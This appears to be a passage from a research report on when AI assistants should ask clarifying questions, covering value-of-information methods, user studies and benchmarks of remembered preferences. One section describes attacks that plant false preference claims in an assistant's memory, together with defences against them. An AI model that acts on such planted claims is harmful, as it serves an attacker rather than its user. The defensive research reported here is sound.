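A simplified version shows where the two thresholds come from. Suppose the user gains 10 points from a wanted calendar entry, loses 5 from an unwanted one and loses 1 from being asked a question. Asking gains 10 points if the user wants the entry and loses 1 either way, so it is better than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants the entry is above 10%. Adding the entry without asking saves 1 point but risks losing 5, so it is better than asking only when that probability is above 80%. If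 the user would lose 90 points from an unwanted entry, perhaps because it also sends invitations to clients, the upper threshold rises to about 99%. If the loss from an unwanted entry is still 5 points but a question loses more than about 3.3, asking is never the best choice.

A LookOut user may not want a calendar entry at all, whereas someone who asks for a flight wants one. Doing nothing is usually a safe choice when nobody has asked for help, but it is a poor response to a direct request.

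### Testing the rule on four tasks

A real request usually has more than two possible meanings, so the general rule compares the best action now with the best action after each possible answer:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − (value of the best action now)

The expected benefit of an answer can't be negative if the probabilities are right, because the assistant can ignore the answer. The benefit is zero if every answer would lead to the same action. The assistant asks only if the expected benefit is greater than the burden of asking.

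In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models make this calculation before each question. The model assigned a probability to each thing the user might want. It then predicted how a user who wanted that thing would answer a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, and re-estimated the probabilities for each possible answer.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks. In a guessing game, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1. In a medical version based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it had to pick one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In a flight task, it received five of a user's past choices and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. In a shopping task, the researchers deleted details such as size and colour from the request. The flight task is the closest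 to a remembered preference, because the model already has some evidence about the user and must decide whether that evidence is enough.

The researchers compared the method with asking nothing, asking a set number of questions, letting the model decide when it felt ready, and asking until confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions. The two failures came when questions were most expensive. These are the scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and medical tasks together:

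| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0.00 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changes from row to row, so any single threshold would have been the wrong choice at some costs. The comparison also favors the alternatives, because the researchers chose each one's best setting after trying several, while the new method had no setting to adjust. But at the highest cost, the new method did worse than a model that never asked. Accurate estimates would rarely lead to that result, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

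The method depends on the model's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Errors in probability do more damage when the stakes are high, as they are with diseases. Suppose the travel assistant is 97% sure when it should be 90% sure. It will value a question about the non-refundable ticket at 3 instead of 10. If asking costs 5, it will skip a question it should have asked.

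The experiments also penalized every question in a task equally and drew the questions from a prepared set. In practice, the fifth question a user is asked in a morning is probably more annoying than the first, and an assistant has to think of its own questions.

### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a system called REVOIR that writes its own questions in ordinary language. It needs no extra training. Before each turn, a language model works through four steps, shown here for the flight request:

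1. It writes several hypotheses about what the user wants, such as "the cheapest flight at any hour" or "the cheapest that arrives well before nine". It scores how well each fits the conversation and turns the scores into weights.
2. It drafts an action, such as booking the 8.10 arrival, and estimates how good the result would be under each hypothesis. The weighted average, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting now.
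3. It drafts several questions. For each one, it plays the part of the user under each hypothesis, writes the answer that user would give, updates the weights, and estimates how well it could then act. The average result, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting now. Otherwise it acts.

When the user can correct the assistant afterwards, the value of acting also includes what the assistant would learn from the correction. Under REVOIR, a quick attempt can therefore be the least burdensome way to find out what someone wants.

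REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. For example, the answer to "Who is paying?" may not change the booking by itself, but it may lead the assistant to ask "What is your employer's limit?", and the answer to that does change the booking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a simulated household robot that prepares breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. All the systems used the language model Llama 3.1 70B or a fine-tuned version of it. The first column of scores is for people whose preferences had appeared in the system's training or examples, and the second is for new people.

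| System | Familiar people | New people | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | About 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | About 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | About 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other people's preferences | 58.8% | 56.0% | About 2 |
| Told the preferences in advance | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

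With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned system, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The result for new people is the fairer comparison, because the examples for familiar people included the person being served.

Weighing asking against acting explains only part of this improvement. The versions in the table also judged each possible preference separately, so an answer about milk didn't affect the estimate for toast. Another version made the same comparison but judged whole sets of preferences at once. Without examples, it satisfied only 33–36%, about the same as an ordinary prompted model. A sound rule for asking helps little if the assistant can't represent which preferences it is unsure about. Memory systems that compress a user's remarks into a general summary could have the same problem, because the assistant can no longer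 doubt one preference while trusting the rest.

The gains were smaller in the other test, which used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a title shared by several films. It compared REVOIR with ReAct, a standard prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B and a low limit on message length, REVOIR asked about half as many questions as ReAct, but its answers were no better. It scored 0.537 for correctness after about two questions, and ReAct scored 0.541 after almost four.

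The researchers also tested a version that chose the questions that would most reduce its uncertainty about the user's meaning. With the highest length limit, it asked nine questions and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked fewer than six and scored 0.553. This fits Howard's argument, since some of the extra questions reduced uncertainty that made no difference to the answer.

When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions at every length limit. The total number of questions and corrections also fell in six of the seven settings. A system that asked until its certainty reached a fixed level went from about four questions to ten. The researchers had to retune that level for every model, both with and without user corrections. The best level ranged from 0.25 to 0.85, on a scale from 0 (no idea) to 1 (certain). For the 70B model, it was higher when users could correct mistakes,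 although correction ought to make certainty less important.

More reasoning didn't lead ordinary models to ask when they should. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, prompted with ReAct, asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low", and its answers didn't steadily improve. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that these models use the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they need more information. For example, an assistant could reason at length about the best 8.10 flight without considering whether the user wants an 8.10 flight.

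Some models answered every likely version of the question instead of asking which one the user meant. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the Santa from each film, and its direct answers scored higher than all the systems that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalise length, which favoured this approach. It is still a sensible alternative to asking when the user only wants information, but not when the assistant has to act on a single choice, such as which ticket to buy.

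Language models simulated the users in all these tests. When people read 89 of the conversations, they agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject the answer in 72 cases. But they agreed with only eight of its 18 rejections, so real users might accept more first attempts and need fewer questions. The researchers also tried a simulated user who declined to answer a fifth of the questions, with replies like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still scored at or near the top, although its model of the user didn't account for such replies.

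### When in a task to ask

The same answer can be worth a lot at the start of a job and nothing at the end. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by giving AI agents 84 instructions, each with one piece of information removed. They supplied the missing piece after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally needs. The agents couldn't ask for it themselves, so the results don't depend on how good they were at asking.

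The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The "goal" is what the user wants produced, and the "source" is the data the agent should use.

| When the agent got the information | Goal, short tasks with software tools | Source, short tasks with software tools | Goal, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
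| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

On the short tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 70% no longer helped. Information about the source lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the work already depends on the missing information. An agent that misunderstands the goal can waste every step, while one that lacks a file name can do other things first and may find the file itself.

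In their coding results, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work succeeded far more often than those that never learned it, perhaps because code is easy to go back and edit. These results don't support their other conclusion, that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the variation within the coding column may be due to chance.

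These results suggest that a travel assistant should ask about "cheapest" before it buys the flight, since the hotel and the airport transfer depend on the arrival time. It can wait to ask about seats until it sees the seat map. The best time to ask is usually after the assistant has checked what it can for itself and before the first step that would be hard to undo.

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point during simulated office work, with 100 sessions each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Google's Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers say none of them asked at the best time. They are probably right about Gemini, but the evidence on the other two is weak, because supplying a missing goal made no reliable difference at any stage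 of this set of office tasks. Asking about the goal late may therefore have done little harm.

### When the record can't settle the matter

Sometimes an assistant can't resolve a doubt by checking its memory, because the record would look the same either way. Suppose its memory contains "always book the cheapest flight" and a newer line, "prefers flexible business fares". The user may have been promoted, or they may have pasted in a travel agency's newsletter and the memory system recorded the sales pitch as their own view.

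Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, study how an assistant can tell a real change of mind from a false claim that someone planted in its memory. Simple defences rely on how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference and where the new claim came from. A rule based on these two facts can accept a planted claim or reject a real change. The researchers prove that the rates of these two errors must add up to at least 1 − δ, where δ measures how different real and planted claims look on those two facts. It runs from 0, when they look identical, to 1, when they never look alike.

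In 480 matched pairs of simulated histories, δ was about 0.34, so the two error rates had to total at least 0.66. A filter that trusted only the user's own messages accepted 21% of planted claims and rejected 46% of real changes, for a total of 0.67, almost exactly the minimum. No rule using the same two facts could have done much better. A separate program that read the whole history did do much better, averaging about 16.5% errors across the two kinds of claim.

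A question gets round this limit because it brings in new information. Hossain and colleagues show that asking is worthwhile when

*e* > κ + ε,

where *e* is the chance of error without asking, κ is the cost of a question and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. This is the earlier rule with an allowance for unreliable answers. In the terms used for the flight, an assistant that simply acts on the answer should ask when *c* < (1 − *p* − ε)(*G* + *L*). If 8% of answers are wrong, perhaps because users reply without reading properly, the question about the spoiled morning is worth at most 0.3, down from 1.5. An assistant that is already 90% sure gains little from a source that is right 92% of the time.

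In the simulations, answers were wrong 8% of the time, and the penalty to the user for waiting one turn was about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The total of 0.17 is well below 0.33, the average error of the best rule using only the two facts, and about equal to the error of the program that read the whole history. The researchers warn that the waiting penalty may not be in the same units as the errors, so these comparisons are only rough. If an assistant makes good use of its records, asking every time is probably not worthwhile, though asking in the most doubtful cases still can be.

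The full CAPTURE system asks the user a question in only about 8% of interactions. Without the questions, the share of planted claims that affected a response rose from 11.5% to 16.5%, and the share of real changes it followed fell from 83.5% to about 80%. Adding questions to a simpler memory system gave a similar benefit, cutting successful attacks from 34.8% to 30.5%. The questions help, but most of CAPTURE's protection comes from the part that judges new claims against the user's history.

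CAPTURE asks when its uncertainty passes a fixed level, rather than applying the researchers' own rule. They set that level to allow at most one question in twelve interactions, and it is the same for the tone of an email as for a large payment. About a fifth of CAPTURE's questions were unnecessary by the benchmark's labels, and it failed to ask in 30% of the cases that called for a question.

The proof also assumes that an attacker can't tamper with the user's answer, and that answers are equally reliable in every situation. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how accurate real people's answers are. For example, someone who has just been promoted may not know yet whether they want business fares.

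### What the cost of a question leaves out

All these methods need a number for how much a question burdens the user, and nobody knows that number for a particular user at a particular moment. REVOIR lets users set how many words they are willing to read and write in each message, and penalizes only messages that go over the limit. That limit is easy to specify, but even a short question like "Still the cheapest?" can be very unwelcome during a funeral. Experiments have measured how people react to questions, which is better evidence than a word count. An assistant could also learn from the user's behaviour, for example by asking less after several replies of "whatever you think".

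Asking can also intrude on a user's privacy. Dong and colleagues note that clearing up an ambiguity may require sensitive information, and they argue that users should always be able to decline a question or tell the assistant to proceed without asking. Someone who wants a flight home on Thursday may not want to explain that they have a hospital appointment on Friday. The assistant can ask what time they need to be back without asking why they chose Thursday, even if it would learn more from the reason.

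The formula can also recommend too few questions, because it counts only the outcome. If an assistant is 99.9% sure that a user would accept a job offer, a question has almost no value by this calculation, yet the user would have every right to be angry if it accepted on their behalf. People care about making some decisions themselves, as well as about how those decisions turn out. We can add a term *r* for the harm of deciding without them, even correctly:

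*c* < (1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*) + *r*.

With this term, the assistant should ask even when certain of the answer, if *r* exceeds the cost of asking. For most flights *r* is close to zero, since few people feel wronged when an assistant correctly guesses which ticket they want. For a job offer or a message to an estranged parent, *r* can outweigh everything else in the formula.

But nobody can measure *r*, and a designer who sets it high everywhere will build an assistant that asks about everything. As in agency law, the best guide is what the user has delegated. Someone who says "just sort out the trip" has chosen not to think about flights, and asking them to approve each leg would override that choice.

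## What do studies of clarifying questions show?

Whether to ask depends on how much a question helps and how much it bothers people, and researchers have measured some of both. They did the first large studies on search engines, because these can show a question above the results. Later studies cover chatbots and coding agents. Nearly all of the studies, early and late, are about a first question on an unclear request, not a second question about something the user has already said.

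### Questions in search engines

*Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much one question could improve a search. The study used 198 vague searches, such as "dinosaur", which had 762 possible meanings in total. Some crowdworkers wrote questions about the searches. Others were told what an imaginary searcher wanted and answered the questions as that person. The top result was relevant 19% of the time without a question, and 50% of the time with the best question for each search.

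The researchers picked the best questions by looking at the answers, which a real system can't do. They also tested a model that had to choose without seeing the answers, on a larger set that included exchanges of several questions. The model's questions raised the figure only from 18% to 27%, and the worst available questions lowered it to 15%. The model's questions improved the results for 45% of the meanings and made them worse for 19%. Some of the harm came from old search software that matched words. One worker gave a clear answer about dogs getting too hot, which a current assistant would understand, but the results got worse, probably because the useful pages used different words.

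Participants in that study weren't looking for anything themselves, whereas *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) used logs of real searches on Microsoft's Bing. Bing had shown users a question with up to five clickable answers 74.6 million times. Click rates for different question templates differed by as much as 500%. General questions like "What would you like to know about…?" got fewer clicks than questions that suit only certain searches, like "Who are you shopping for?" *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) also found specific questions more effective than generic ones. For the work trip, this favours "Is it all right to land at 8.10?" over "Do you have any travel preferences?"

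The Bing study gives click rates only relative to the average, so it doesn't show what share of people answered. A click also doesn't prove that the question helped. Dissatisfaction, inferred from signs such as quickly rewording a search, was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used the questions than in Bing searches overall. But Bing asked about only some searches, and users chose whether to respond, so the questions may not have caused the difference.

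*Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, also points out that searchers can skip a clarifying question and go straight to the results below it. But when an assistant stops to ask before buying a ticket, the user has to answer or go without the ticket.

### Good questions and bad ones

*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) reports a large user study in which good questions improved people's search performance and satisfaction. Poor and middling questions did harm, and people may have been better off with no questions.

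In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues ran a related experiment in which 89 people recruited online completed 241 search sessions. The questions came from a prepared set that experts and pilot users had rated for quality. In one task, participants looked for information about Bellevue, Washington. A low-quality question asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York, a medium-quality one asked whether they meant Bellevue in Nebraska, and a high-quality one asked which Bellevue they meant and listed five.

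| Questions shown | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Found it helpful | Time per session | Correct results per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 67 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only low-quality | 3.00 | 22% | 69 seconds | 1.9 |
| Only medium-quality | 3.63 | 50% | 56 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only high-quality | 3.65 | 72% | 90 seconds | 2.0 |
| One after every search, including some high-quality | 3.32 | 62% | 109 seconds | 1.4 |

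People were most satisfied and found correct results fastest when they saw only good questions. When a question followed every search, satisfaction fell to the same level as with no questions, and people took longer to find correct results. But 89 people is a small sample for this many conditions, and a difference of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. Bad questions lowered satisfaction in both studies, but middling questions did harm in the first and worked almost as well as good ones in the second.

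A bad question may also affect how people respond to the next one. When a good question followed another good one, people spent an average of 31 seconds on the results page and saved 1.5 results, compared with 18 seconds and 0.8 results when a good question followed a bad one. There was a lot of variation around these averages, but an assistant that opens with a needless question may get less attention when it later asks a useful one.

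### How often language models ask

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 written conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another. At each of that person's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write its own reply to the conversation so far. Teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8% of messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5. In the emotional support conversations, supporters asked one in 3.1% of messages and GPT-3.5 never did.

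The researchers also tried a prompt designed to make GPT-3.5 ask more in the support conversations. Follow-up questions, which seek more detail, rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. Clarifying questions, which check what someone meant, rose only to 1.2%, and the model asked them at the same points as people no more often than expected by chance.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) later used logs of real chatbot use and found that language models clarified in 2% of their turns and their users in 6%. The paper describes models as three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. This comparison is easy to misread, because the humans in it are the people the assistants were helping. When people played the assistant in a separate set of conversations, they also clarified in 2% of their turns. The 2023 experiment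 is better evidence that models ask too little, because the model and the people replied to the same messages.

In the logs, the models often gave more than the user had reasonably asked for instead of asking a question. They did this in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. Users of the chatbots corrected the assistant or reworded their request in about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% for users who had a human assistant. The tasks differed, so the models' failure to ask may not explain the whole gap. Trouble also tended to continue. In one set of logs, 12% of users' first turns showed this kind of trouble, but after one such turn, the chance that the user's next turn would also show it was 30%.

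Shaikh and colleagues then collected 1,740 real opening requests, some of which called for a question, and set aside part of the collection to test models. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded with the right kind of question only about 2% of the time when one was needed, and correctly didn't ask 96% of the time when none was needed. But another model had decided which requests needed a question by predicting how the user would continue, and its predictions were only moderately accurate, so some of the "failures" may have been reasonable answers.

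Those models are now old, and coding agents behave differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a blog summary by the software company Cosmic, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

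| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather test results or other diagnostic information | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for a missing password or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

So most stops weren't about a vague request. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the stops. The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, before Claude Code made auto mode its usual default, so today's rate could be quite different.

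### Whether asking improves the work

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents benefit from asking clarifying questions. A language model rewrote 500 real reports of software problems, removing most of the detail. The agents worked from the full report, from the short version alone, or from the short version with another language model to ask. This other model had the full report and could answer only from it.

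Every model solved significantly more problems when it had to ask questions, up to 74% more than without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The researchers required questions in this test because the models mostly didn't ask without an instruction. When the researchers encouraged questions but let the models decide, most struggled to tell a complete report from an incomplete one, though Claude Sonnet 4 judged this correctly 89% of the time.

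These results probably exaggerate the benefit of asking real people. The simulated user always replied, never got annoyed and had every missing detail in writing, whereas a real person who writes "the login page is broken" may not know the exact error message. The short reports also left out more than real users' vague reports usually do.

Some answers helped more than others. Agents could ask which files to change, but they could also find them on their own. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% of the problems where it got this information and 61% of the others. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the information, 52% against 55%, because it often searched the code again for files the user had just named. *Asking What Matters* (2026) follows up by measuring how much each type of missing information affects success, then training a model to ask about the types that matter most.

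### What questions cost people

The most obvious drawback of asking is the time it takes. In the experiment by Zou, Sun and colleagues, sessions with a question after every search lasted 35 to 42 seconds longer than sessions with none, although people also searched more in them. With an agent, the delay depends on whether the user is watching. A user at the keyboard can answer a question about the airport transfer in five seconds, but if the user has gone to lunch, the whole booking is delayed by an hour.

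Measuring only time can miss the harm an interruption does, because people can make up lost time by working harder. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke had 48 people answer office emails, and interrupted some of them with questions by phone or instant message. The interrupted people finished sooner, in about 20 minutes instead of 23, and made no more errors. But they wrote shorter replies and reported more stress, frustration and effort.

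People will answer many questions if they can see progress. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had people search for products by answering questions about them. Participants answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they found the product, though some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful. But these were volunteers in an experiment, and someone asking an assistant to book a flight would surely give up well before the eleventh question.

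Between 12% and 17% of the answers were also wrong, in that they contradicted the description of the product the person was trying to find. At that error rate, asking doesn't help an assistant that is already 90% sure and would just act on the answer. People probably make fewer mistakes about their own travel plans than about a product description, though.

A question can also suggest that the assistant wasn't listening. Satisfaction scores may include some of the resulting irritation, but they don't measure it separately. For Qwen 3 Coder, the impression would have been correct, since it asked for information and then didn't use it. An assistant that asks which flight the user wants and then books the cheapest regardless of the answer does more damage than one that never asked, because the user has made the effort to answer and now has reason to ignore the next question.

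### Four ways to ask

Suppose a user has told an assistant to "always book the cheapest flight," and the assistant is unsure whether that covers a work trip. It could ask an open question ("What matters most on this trip?"), offer a choice ("Cheapest again, or the one that arrives by eight?") or ask for confirmation ("Cheapest again?"). It could also state an assumption and act on it unless the user objects ("I'll book the cheapest at noon unless you'd rather have another").

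According to Zou, Sun and colleagues, an earlier study by Zamani's group found that a question with options worked better than the same kind of options without a question. Zamani and colleagues also found that the number of options made little difference on Bing. Questions with two options got slightly fewer clicks than those with three to five, perhaps because two didn't cover everything people wanted.

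The Bellevue questions come close to comparing a confirmation with a choice. People clicked an answer to 66% of the medium-quality questions and 63% of the high-quality ones, and were about equally satisfied with both. But the researchers sorted questions by quality, not form, so these figures don't directly compare the two forms. The confirmation about Nebraska was also more useful than a plain yes-or-no question, because its second answer was "No, Bellevue in Washington." An assistant can also name an alternative, by asking "Cheapest again, or the evening before?"

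The evidence on open questions is mixed. In one search that Aliannejadi and colleagues describe, asking what someone wanted to know about a particular high school moved the right page almost to the top of the results. On Bing, general open questions got few clicks, possibly because users could ignore them, whereas Aliannejadi and colleagues' crowdworkers were paid to type a full answer. A busy traveller is more like the Bing user, so an open question makes sense mainly when the assistant can't guess the likely options.

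When an assistant states an assumption and it's right, the user doesn't have to do anything. The simulated users described earlier, who could correct a system after it acted, needed fewer questions. Real users of Claude Code also move towards letting it act and correcting it when needed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic doesn't report whether their work turned out better than if Claude had asked first. Programmers can also test and undo most of what an agent does, whereas a user can't undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

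### When the question shapes the answer

All four methods assume that the user already has a preference to report, but people often work out what they want while answering. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this in a 1971 paper, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets of about equal value. In each pair, one bet had a good chance of winning a small prize and the other had a small chance of winning a large one. People first chose between the bets and later put a price on each.

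Many people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this every time they chose the safer bet. People seem to focus more on the size of the prize when setting a price and more on the odds when choosing. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference when asked for it, and that the method of asking affects the preference they form.

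A traveller could do the same with flights. If shown both, they might pick the evening flight because arriving on time matters most. If asked how much extra they would pay to arrive the night before, they might think about money and say £40. That is less than the £70 price difference, so it implies choosing the 8.10 arrival. Both answers are honest, and the assistant has no neutral way of asking that would show which one is the real preference.

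The order and length of the answers can also affect which one people choose. Zamani and colleagues compared Bing questions that were identical except that two neighbouring answers had swapped places. With two options, the same answer got more clicks on the left in 56% of cases, where 50% would mean that position had no effect. With four or five options, first place gave no advantage over second, but longer answers attracted more clicks. These small effects would most influence someone who hardly cares which flight they take. That person loses little, unless the assistant earns a commission on one of the flights.

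Showing people real flights, with prices and arrival times, at least lets them respond to the actual trade-off. They may not know that they dislike a 4 a.m. start until they see how much it would save them. The assistant still influences the answer by choosing which flights to show, so it should store the options along with the answer. For example, it should record "Chose the evening flight over the 8.10 for £70 more, before a 9 a.m. meeting" rather than "Prefers evening flights", which generalises from a single choice.

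### Asking again about something already said

An assistant that remembers a preference already has a likely answer, and the user may expect it not to ask. These studies don't isolate that situation. In the search experiments, the system knew nothing about the user beyond the current session. The coding agents had an incomplete report, and the 1,740 chatbot requests were the first messages in their conversations. Anthropic's categories don't separate questions about a new problem from questions the user had already answered.

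The assistant can use the old answer to ask a more specific question, which the search studies suggest is better. "You wanted the cheapest flight for your summer holiday. Does that go for work trips too?" shows that the assistant remembers the preference and has noticed a relevant difference. "Do you have a budget?" asks for some of the same information but makes the assistant sound as if it has forgotten. The first version will probably irritate people less, though the search and coding experiments don't test this.

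In the studies of phone permissions and medical wishes, people answered the same question more than once, and many gave a different answer the second time. But the changed answers don't show how much people minded being asked again.

Asking again can also leave the assistant less certain. If the user says "whatever's cheapest" in May but picks the evening flight when asked again in October, the assistant might conclude that the preference has changed, that it never covered work trips, or that one of the answers was careless. Asking "Is that because it's for work?" can settle this, but it adds another question. The assistant could instead book the evening flight, record both answers and the occasion for each, and ask only if the two answers would lead to different tickets for the next request.

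## Do current assistants apply remembered preferences where they fit?

An assistant can only ask whether an old preference still applies if it notices that something has changed. Early tests couldn't show whether assistants noticed, because they mainly measured whether assistants followed preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) paired preferences with requests where an ordinary answer would go against them, such as a dislike of jazz with a question about what to do in New Orleans. A model that applied every preference everywhere could have got full marks, so the test couldn't detect preferences applied where they didn't fit.

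Newer tests include situations where the assistant should not apply the preference, and assistants often apply it anyway. One possible reason is that the assistant has lost the preference or the circumstances that limit it. It may also have both but not recognize that the circumstances matter, or recognize this and still base its answer on the preference.

### How often assistants over-apply

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had ten models write formal messages for invented users. They combined 10 user profiles with 39 messages, such as a loan application to a bank or an explanation of rental history to a tenant screening company. Each profile held about 150 facts and preferences, five of which were preferences about how the assistant should write, including its persona, format and tone, its use of emoji or bold text, and the user's nickname. On average, fewer than two of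 the five suited a given message.

The researchers measured two rates. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that a model applied anyway, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable preferences that it applied. An ideal assistant would misapply 0% and appropriately apply 100%. These are the results for the four largest models, with the ordinary prompt and with one that asked them to include only suitable preferences:

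| Model | Misapplied, ordinary prompt | Appropriately applied, ordinary prompt | Misapplied, selective prompt | Appropriately applied, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. One letter to a tenant screening company described the user's rental history as "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention", because the user liked a comedian's perspective. A letter to an insurance agent introduced its sender as Rambo. Models were especially prone to including nicknames and emoji where they didn't fit. A user who asks an assistant to call them Rambo is telling it how to address them, and a human secretary with the same instruction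 would be unlikely to use the name in the boss's insurance letters.

The four models in the table applied nearly the same share of suitable preferences, but their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. Evidently, a model can get much better at leaving out unsuitable preferences without getting worse at using suitable ones. This doesn't fit Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that models apply all preferences more or less often, without choosing among them. Their conclusion describes the small Mistral 7B model fairly well, since it had a misapplication rate of only 38% but also applied only 50% of the suitable preferences.

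*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models wrongly apply one person's preference to others. In one case, similar to the flight example, a user who normally takes the cheapest option when travelling alone asks about transport for a trip with tired parents and a painful knee. The assistant should suggest a direct or accessible route, even if it costs more. In another case, a user who likes to decide quickly is choosing a venue for a committee. The assistant recommended deciding quickly, although the choice would affect the whole committee. Five models, most of them small or fairly old, over-applied the preference in 14% to 25% of cases like these when given the full earlier conversations.

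*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Within each pair, only the circumstances differ, so that the same preference fits one situation but not the other when the user makes the same request. For example, a user who thinks food isn't worth ordering unless it is mouth-numbingly hot asks, "What should I order?" In one situation, the user is eating alone. In the other, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

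In the test, models either chose among four replies, which were the same in both situations, or wrote their own answers.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
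| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

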